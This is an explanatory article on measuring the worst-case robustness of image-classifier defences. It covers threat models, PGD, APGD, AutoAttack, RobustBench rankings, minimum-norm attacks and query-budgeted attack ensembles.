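# How to evaluate the worst-case robustness of adversarial defences and their cost to clean accuracy

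## What an adversarial attack is and what is measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial attack alters an image slightly so that the classifier returns the wrong label, although a person would still recognise what the image shows. The altered image is called an adversarial example. An adversarial defence is any change to the classifier, its training or its inputs that is meant to keep the labels correct under such attacks.

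Biggio and colleagues (2013) and Szegedy and colleagues (2013) showed that neural networks are vulnerable to such attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists cases outside the laboratory in which altered images made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into the oncoming lane. Attacks are also useful for testing systems that nobody is expected to attack, because a deliberate search for the worst input is much more likely than random testing to find a rare failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

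The network passes the pixel values through layers of weighted sums to produce one score per class, called a logit. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Its gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight or pixel value increases. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

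### Why small changes add up

It is odd at first sight that a change too faint to notice can overturn a confident prediction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier separates two classes by a linear score,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and picks the first class when s is positive. The attacker may change each input by at most ε. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative one. Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No input moves by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of inputs.

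Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the attacker can move the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, which is about 0.96. An image with a score of 0.9, equivalent to 71% confidence in the right class, then falls just below zero and is misclassified. On a real image the total is somewhat lower, because pixels already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. With random noise of the same size, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by only about 0.017.

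This arithmetic is exact for linear models. Goodfellow et al. trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, and 99% once they had shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold, and a single step along the sign of the gradient did fool the networks they tried. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found marked non-linearity even very close to an image, with more of it in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear sum therefore shows that tiny changes can be enough to fool a model, without fully explaining why deep networks fail. The non-linearity is also a reason to distrust attacks that take only one step, because the initial gradient may not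 lead to the worst-case input.

### The threat model

A claim that a classifier is robust needs a threat model to mean anything. The threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

Attacks are usually untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success, whereas a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstand untargeted attacks.

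A norm and a budget define what the attacker may do. The norm measures the size of a change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 may alter every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. Two less common norms describe sparse changes: ℓ0 counts how many pixels differ, and ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.

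The sizes of budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In the linear example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows the score to change by at most 0.28, compared with 0.96 for the ℓ∞ budget.

A budget must also be small enough that the correct answer stays the same. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, adopts established budgets for this reason. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, noise of size 0.2 already makes most images unrecognisable, according to Carlini and colleagues.

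These limits are a convenience, and real attackers may ignore them by, for example, rotating the image or putting a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues still defend the use of norms, because a classifier that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. However, a classifier that withstands small bounded changes may still fail under realistic ones. They also argue that, in fairness to the defender, an attack that exceeds the stated budget may be interesting but does not refute the defender's claim.

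Evaluations are most often too weak because they assume the attacker knows too little. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the defence and attacks the plain classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and the training method, but not the trained parameters or the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows all of these, and an attack at this level is called a white-box attack.

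One defence in their study shows how much the result depends on what the attacker knows. Grosse et al. had trained a network with an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks by an attacker who did not know about the defence. A fully informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes on average only 10% larger than an unprotected network required (an ℓ2 distance of 2.26 instead of 2.05). Even a partly informed attacker, who trained a substitute model on a separate half of the training data, succeeded 98% of the time.

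The 98.5% is accurate, but it is almost worthless as evidence of security. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence an absolute bare minimum, and they ask researchers to stop citing the 2017 paper to justify testing only that. They instead use Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that in any credible threat model, the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. It also argues that slowing an attack down doesn't make a defence more robust. If an attack takes ten seconds per image against one defence and one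 second against another but succeeds equally often, the two defences are equally robust.

Black-box attackers don't have the model's parameters, and they differ in what they can see. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish those who attack a substitute model and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the target, those who can read the target's output probabilities, and those who see only its final label. A worst-case evaluation measures robustness against a white-box attacker. Black-box attacks are mainly useful there for checking whether the white-box attack worked properly.

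### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. For N test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ and a classifier C,

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ],

where δ is the change and the bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is the important part. One bad change among all the allowed ones is enough to turn an image's 1 into a 0. Making no change is also allowed, so an image that the classifier gets wrong when clean counts as wrong here too, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

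There are too many possible images to compute this minimum by trying them all. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number levels, which makes roughly 10 to the power 3,780 candidates around a single photograph. Croce and colleagues note that computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

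Evaluators therefore run attacks, which search for an allowed change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. Finding one shows that the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can check the result by measuring the change and running the altered image through the classifier. A failed attack does not show whether no such change exists or the search missed it, perhaps because it took too few steps or followed an uninformative gradient.

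Every attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which another attack can lower but never raise. (Certified methods prove a lower bound.) For this reason, RobustBench displays the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any valid evaluation, next to the result of its standard test, AutoAttack. Published figures can also be superseded. If a defence reported 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say everyone should cite 80% from then on, because the 99% was wrong.

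How an evaluator combines several attacks can matter as much as which attacks they choose. Suppose a classifier correctly labels nine of ten clean test images. Attack A makes it mislabel images 1, 2 and 3, and attack B makes it mislabel images 3, 4 and 5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
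| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Worst case per image | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 40% |

The attacker can choose a different method for each image, and only images 6 to 9 survive both attacks, so the right estimate is 40%. Listing the attacks separately and quoting the lower figure would overstate it at 60%. In general, the evaluator takes the worst result over all attacks for each image, then averages over the images.

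A second attack lowers the combined figure only if it breaks images that the first did not. If A and B had broken the same three images, the figure would have stayed at 60%, but if they had broken six different ones, it would have been 30%. Adding a near-copy of the first attack therefore changes very little. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole evaluation on this per-image worst case over a large pool of attacks.

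Papers use different denominators for the attack success rate. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only the images that the classifier originally labelled correctly, which gives 5 in 9, or 56%, for the two attacks together in the example. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) uses the error rate over all images, which is 6 in 10 in the example. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues also divide by all images.

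The gap can be several percentage points. In *VanillaBench*, a survey by Bunzel (2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The attack success rate against it is 19.6% by the first convention and 24.7% by the second. A success rate is not usable without its denominator, and robust accuracy over the full test set is safer to compare.

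All of this applies to one value of ε. An image is robust at a given ε exactly when the smallest change that fools the classifier is larger than ε, so robust accuracy is a curve that falls as ε grows. The curves for two defences can cross, so a ranking at one budget, such as 8/255, may not hold at another. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget beyond the standard one, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

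### The benchmark datasets

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of which form the test set. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, so training and attacks both require far more computation. Dong and colleagues, for example, attacked 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images rather than the whole validation set.

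The budgets have settled into convention. The table gives them with the averages that Bunzel computed over 186 models from RobustBench.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

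ImageNet figures look respectable beside those for CIFAR-100, but the attacker there has half the ℓ∞ budget. Comparisons make sense within a row.

Older papers often report results on MNIST, which holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. MNIST takes little compute and is easy to classify, with an ordinary network reaching 99.4% clean accuracy, but results on it are a poor guide to other datasets. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains why. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly black or exactly white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. If the defender rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a common one for MNIST, can push a pixel across the midpoint only if it started in that middle band. Rounding removes every other change. An ordinary network with rounding added had an error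 rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box attack, similar to the best trained defence of the time.

Photographs have no such gap between black and white. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) likewise concluded that thresholding helps mainly on nearly binary data. Even on MNIST, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that the leading defence did little better than rounding and remained highly susceptible to ℓ2 and ℓ0 changes.

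Detectors of adversarial examples can also work on MNIST and fail on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner examined one that told adversarial digits from natural ones by their statistics, and found that it worked because of the image borders. MNIST digits sit in the centre of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and typical attacks change them. On CIFAR-10 the statistical difference disappeared. Another detector used the network's last hidden layer to score how typical an image was. It worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

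Large perturbation budgets on MNIST can make robust accuracy misleading. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy model that rounds its inputs, so its label stays the same under ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.5. Some of these changes alter which digit a person reads, but the model keeps the old label, and robust accuracy counts this wrong answer as correct. Success on MNIST is only a preliminary test of a defence, and meaningful evidence starts with CIFAR-10.

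### The main families of defence

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. It has the best record. The most robust of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested were adversarially trained, as are the leading RobustBench entries. Input cleaning transforms the image before classification, for instance by JPEG compression or with a generative model, to try to remove the attacker's change. Randomisation makes random changes to the input or the network so that the attacker cannot predict the exact computation. Detection rejects images that look adversarial and leaves the classifier unchanged. Certified methods prove for individual images that no change within the budget alters the label.

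## Running strong general-purpose attacks

Most white-box evaluations start from projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats two operations. It moves the image a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls the result back inside the perturbation budget if it has strayed outside. Under the ℓ∞ norm, one step is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign ∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y) ),

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, y the correct label, L the loss, η the step size and P the projection. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly η. The projection then resets any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker instead follows the gradient scaled to length one, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if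 it is too long.

The projection has to happen at every step. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped how far ℓ1 attacks could move any single pixel value. Enforcing the cap throughout the attack gave success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than running the attack without it and clipping the finished image. Clipping at the end removes part of the change when the attack can no longer make up for it elsewhere.

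### Step size, steps and restarts

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is equivalent to PGD with one step of size ε from the original image. FGSM is not a test of robustness, because networks are not linear. Suppose ε is 8/255 and the loss rises for the first 3/255 in the direction of the step, then falls. FGSM moves the full 8/255 and passes the peak, while PGD with steps of 1/255 stays close to it.

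Networks trained on FGSM examples sometimes learn this kind of loss surface, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. They withstand FGSM, but PGD with small steps makes them misclassify nearly every image. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a low-compute form of adversarial training avoided this failure in only half its runs until the researchers added a safeguard. The researchers tested the networks with ten-step PGD during training and with stronger attacks at the end.

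PGD can also be weak if the evaluator chooses a poor step size. With steps of ε/100, the attack needs 100 steps to reach the edge of the budget and 200 to cross from one side to the other. With steps of 2ε, it can only jump from edge to edge. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes in this range. The loss levelled off after a few steps at all but the smallest sizes, and the smallest sizes did not give better final results. An attack reported as "1,000-step PGD" may therefore have stopped improving early on.

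Their replacement, automatic PGD (APGD), leaves the evaluator only the number of steps to choose. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far. It also blends each new move with a quarter of the previous one, which steadies the early, large steps. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. The exceptions were mainly models with masked gradients, on which PGD with 2ε steps worked best.

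A random restart runs the attack again from a different random point within the perturbation budget, in case the first run got stuck at a poor local maximum. Each restart takes as much computation as a full run and often adds little. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, found that starting from a random point instead of the original image typically changed success rates by 0.1 percentage points or less.

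Running a targeted attack towards each of several wrong classes usually lowers measured robust accuracy more than restarting an untargeted attack. The evaluator still counts any wrong label as a success. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted restarts on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, using a version of APGD. The targeted runs gave the lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, and for one defence they gave 35.93% where the untargeted runs gave 48.41%. On MNIST the untargeted runs mostly did better.

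### The choice of loss

An attacker cannot follow the gradient of the label itself, because the label changes in a jump. PGD needs a smooth substitute, and the usual one is cross-entropy, which is also the standard training loss:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the zⱼ are the logits and p_y is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The correct class has the weight p_y − 1, and every other class i has the weight pᵢ. If the network is extremely confident, all of these weights are close to zero.

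If a network gives an image logits of (5, 2, 1) for three classes, the first of which is correct, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The weights are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017, so the attack has a direction to follow. Multiplying the logits by 100 for every image changes no predictions, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the second class now has a probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹³¹, and standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer rounds this probability to zero and the correct class's probability to one. Every weight is then zero, so PGD never moves and the evaluator records the image as robust.

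Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits (5, 2, 1), it is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. For (500, 200, 100), it is −300/400, which is again −0.75. The loss is positive only when the label is wrong. An older alternative, the Carlini–Wagner loss, uses the top half of the fraction alone. It doesn't saturate as cross-entropy does, but it still depends on the scale, going from −3 to −300 in the example.

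A defence can appear robust when an attack uses one loss and fail when it uses another. A CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon et al. classified 81.30% of clean images correctly and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% under APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss. The same change of loss reduced the accuracy of a model by Pang et al. from 89.48% to zero.

The loss also matters on less extreme models. Across the 43 ℓ∞ models that Croce and Hein tested, replacing the best fixed-step PGD with APGD, while keeping cross-entropy, lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it further, to 48.53%.

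The two losses can also be used in sequence. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, initialised an untargeted attack with cross-entropy and ran the main search with DLR, adding a few steps in between to stabilise it. On a large CIFAR-10 model, the hybrid lowered robust accuracy to 70.74% in 1,372 seconds. Targeted APGD lowered it to 70.73% but took 9,897 seconds, while untargeted APGD lowered it only to 73.48% with cross-entropy alone and 71.61% with DLR alone. The hybrid's result was within 0.2 points of the targeted attack's on 11 of 12 models. On the other, a model for house-number photographs, the hybrid left robust accuracy 0.7 points higher.

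### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same 2020 paper, combines four attacks with fixed settings. It runs them in this order and passes on only the images that are still classified correctly:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy**, untargeted, for 100 steps. This is the cheapest member and breaks most of the images that can be broken.
2. **APGD with the targeted DLR loss**, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. It is the most reliable member, and makes up for cross-entropy's failures.
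3. **FAB** (fast adaptive boundary), also with nine target classes. It looks for the smallest change that causes an error, by treating the boundary between two classes as locally flat and repeatedly projecting the image onto it. Because it minimises distance instead of maximising a loss, it can succeed on different images.
4. **Square Attack**, with up to 5,000 queries. It changes random square patches and keeps a change only if the output scores get worse for the correct class. It uses no gradients, so it still works when a defence has made them useless (gradient masking).

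Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published models that have no random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the two results differed by 0.03 points. Its developers had used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image.

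Five CIFAR-10 models show how differently the members performed. Madry et al. used standard adversarial training, Wang and Zhang proposed a faster variant, and Xiao et al. built a network that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. The other two models are by Pang et al. and Atzmon et al. All figures are percentages, measured at budgets of 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031.

| Defence | Clean | Reported robust | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
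|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry et al. | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Pang et al. | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon et al. | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao et al. | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the reported figures, Wang and Zhang's defence was nearly 20 percentage points more robust than plain adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it was 17 points less robust. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, FAB was the strongest against that model but did not fool Xiao et al.'s model on any image, where Square Attack was the strongest. Targeted APGD was within 12 points of the strongest attack on all 49 models, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on at least one model.

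Croce and Hein did not present AutoAttack as the strongest possible attack. They recommended it as the minimum test for any new defence.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, which may be lower than the AutoAttack figure. These were the leading CIFAR-10 entries at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 in April 2026:

| Rank | Entry | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
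|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson et al., WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse, added to entry 1 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson et al., WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Peng et al., RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Wang et al., WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

Bunzel gives 75.28% for the most robust model in the July 2026 tabulation. This is the AutoAttack figure for the second entry, and a stronger attack has since lowered it. *MeanSparse* (2024), which reported the figure as a record, makes a trained network's internal features sparser by adding an operation to it. When evaluators ran APGD with a smooth substitute for that operation in the gradient calculation, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without MeanSparse. The same happened to its other high-ranking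 entries, with robust accuracy falling from 72.08% to 68.94% on Peng et al.'s network and from 44.78% to 42.25% on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, where the unmodified network has 42.66%.

The CIFAR-10 list has no entries from after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson et al.'s model, which was trained on 300 million synthetic images, as number one. Bunzel's table covers the same number of models as the April list. Madry et al.'s 2018 model, with 44.04% robust accuracy, now ranks 79th.

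Only four of the 98 defended models have a best known robust accuracy more than one percentage point below their AutoAttack result. Two are MeanSparse entries, one is a network built from differential equations (71.28% to 64.20%), and one is Xiao et al.'s, now at 7.40%. This suggests that AutoAttack is reliable on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because an entry that nobody has attacked further shows no gap.

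### Cheaper and stronger substitutes

AutoAttack is slow on large models. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* that testing the top two CIFAR-10 entries takes 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single V100 graphics processor.

Much of that time goes into attacks that break no additional images. Melis and colleagues counted queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their success rates include images that the model already misclassified. Against one adversarially trained WideResNet, APGD with cross-entropy reached a success rate of 28.6% with 196 queries per image. Adding targeted APGD raised the rate to 32.2% and the total to 1,440 queries. FAB and Square Attack brought the total to 6,683 queries without breaking another image. The pattern was almost the same on two other adversarially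 trained models. But on a fourth model, whose defence relied on masked gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* likewise reports that FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples on its models that APGD had missed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omitted FAB as ineffective and tested on a fixed quarter of the images. Its figures were about 0.5% above the leaderboard's, so they can safely be compared only with each other.

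Dropping the last two attacks is reasonable while a defence is still in development. It is riskier for the final figure, because the evaluator doesn't know beforehand whether the gradients are reliable, and Square Attack is the attack most likely to reveal when they aren't. FAB has also been useful in the past, as Wang and Zhang's model shows.

Pan and colleagues propose a replacement, the Constraint Relaxation Attack, which lets the search leave the budget temporarily. With a budget of 8/255, the attack allows perturbations of up to 12/255 for the first ten steps, returns to 8/255, and then briefly tightens the limit to 4/255 at step 20. It repeats this cycle every 30 steps with progressively smaller deviations from the budget, and counts a success only if the image still fools the network after the perturbation is clipped to 8/255. Changing the limit helps the search escape poor local maxima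 inside the budget. The attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes on average. However, it relies on gradients throughout, so it has no gradient-free fallback like Square Attack.

An attack's strength also depends on its software implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one public library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Some other implementations crashed. An evaluator can guard against such problems by first attacking a model whose robust accuracy is known and checking that the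 result matches.

### Minimum-norm attacks and robustness curves

PGD and most of AutoAttack search for any error within a fixed budget ε. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that causes an error. It can do this by shrinking the budget after each success and widening it after each failure. For every image x, the attack returns a distance d(x) that is never smaller than the true minimum.

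One run therefore gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, called the robustness–perturbation curve. Its height at each ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε. Suppose two attacks find these distances, in units of 1/255, for four correctly classified images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 8.00 |
| Attack B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 7.75 |
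| Smaller of the two | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 7.50 |

At a budget of 8/255, the model still classifies two images correctly under attack A and one under attack B, so B is the better test. At 4/255, A is the better test, because the model classifies three images correctly under A and all four under B. The bottom row gives the best estimate at both budgets. Scionis and colleagues compute the curve of that row over a whole pool of attacks and call it the attack frontier.

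The area under the curve equals the mean distance here, and a smaller area means a stronger attack. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI), which Scionis and colleagues take from AttackBench, turns the area into a score:

AOI = (R − area of the attack) / (R − area of the frontier),

where R is the clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. In the example R is 1 × 12, so attack A scores (12 − 8)/(12 − 7.5), or 89%, and attack B scores 94%. An attack on the frontier scores 100%.

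### Ensembles built under a query budget

Running every attack with every restart and target class takes too much compute for routine use, so Scionis and colleagues looked for small combinations that come close to the frontier. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of attacks, but only for a single fixed ε.

The study ran seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of APGD, on 30 defended models (20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet), with 1,000 images per model. Its procedure starts with an empty ensemble and, at each stage, gives more queries to whichever attack improves the average AOI most per added query, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can stop early and resume later. Under ℓ∞, for example, the 4,000 queries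 went to three attacks, including 1,700 for restarts of APGD with the DLR loss.

They chose the ensembles using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. The table shows the number of those 13 models on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the standard budget | Mean robust accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack |
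|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensemble's gain over AutoAttack is clearest under ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 20.3% at the standard perturbation budget, and the ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. Even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budget on all 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 queries. Under ℓ∞, the norm used by the main leaderboards, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at the standard budget, by as much as 0.9 points on one ImageNet model. The whole-curve comparison is somewhat rough because AutoAttack gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets and draw straight lines between the results.

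These results give little reason to abandon AutoAttack if only the usual figure at 8/255 is needed. The ensembles are more useful for other norms and for comparing defences over a range of budgets. They can also save time, because further queries can only lower a model's curve. After 4,000 queries, one CIFAR-10 defence was already below a rival's 12,000-query curve, so the other 8,000 queries were unnecessary.

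### Rankings that depend on the budget and the norm

The rankings changed more across budgets than a leaderboard suggests. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places as ε varied. Most of these changes seem to occur below the standard budget, though, since Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves crossed above it.

Changing the norm had a larger effect. A CIFAR-10 model by Wang et al. had 67.8% robust accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ budget but only 10.4% at the standard ℓ1 budget of 12. A model by Gowal et al., also trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞, 16th under ℓ2 and 14th under ℓ1. A model by Jiang et al., trained against ℓ1 attacks, ranked first under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ∞.

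Attacks under the same norm can differ widely. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change, which an attacker can concentrate on a few pixels or spread over many. Shirian and colleagues found that undefended networks were vulnerable to both concentrated and spread-out changes. When they capped the change to any one pixel value at 32/255 or less, ℓ1 attacks kept a median 97% of their success rate. Adversarially trained networks varied more, so a result for concentrated changes may not carry over to spread-out ones.

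Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to rank defences without choosing a single perturbation size ε. For each image, they record the size of the change needed to make the most robust model fail. These distances form a defence frontier, which represents using the best model for each image. A defence's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. Gowal et al.'s model scores 87.7% under ℓ∞ and 54.2% under ℓ2. The ranking of defences hardly changed between 4,000 and 12,000 queries.

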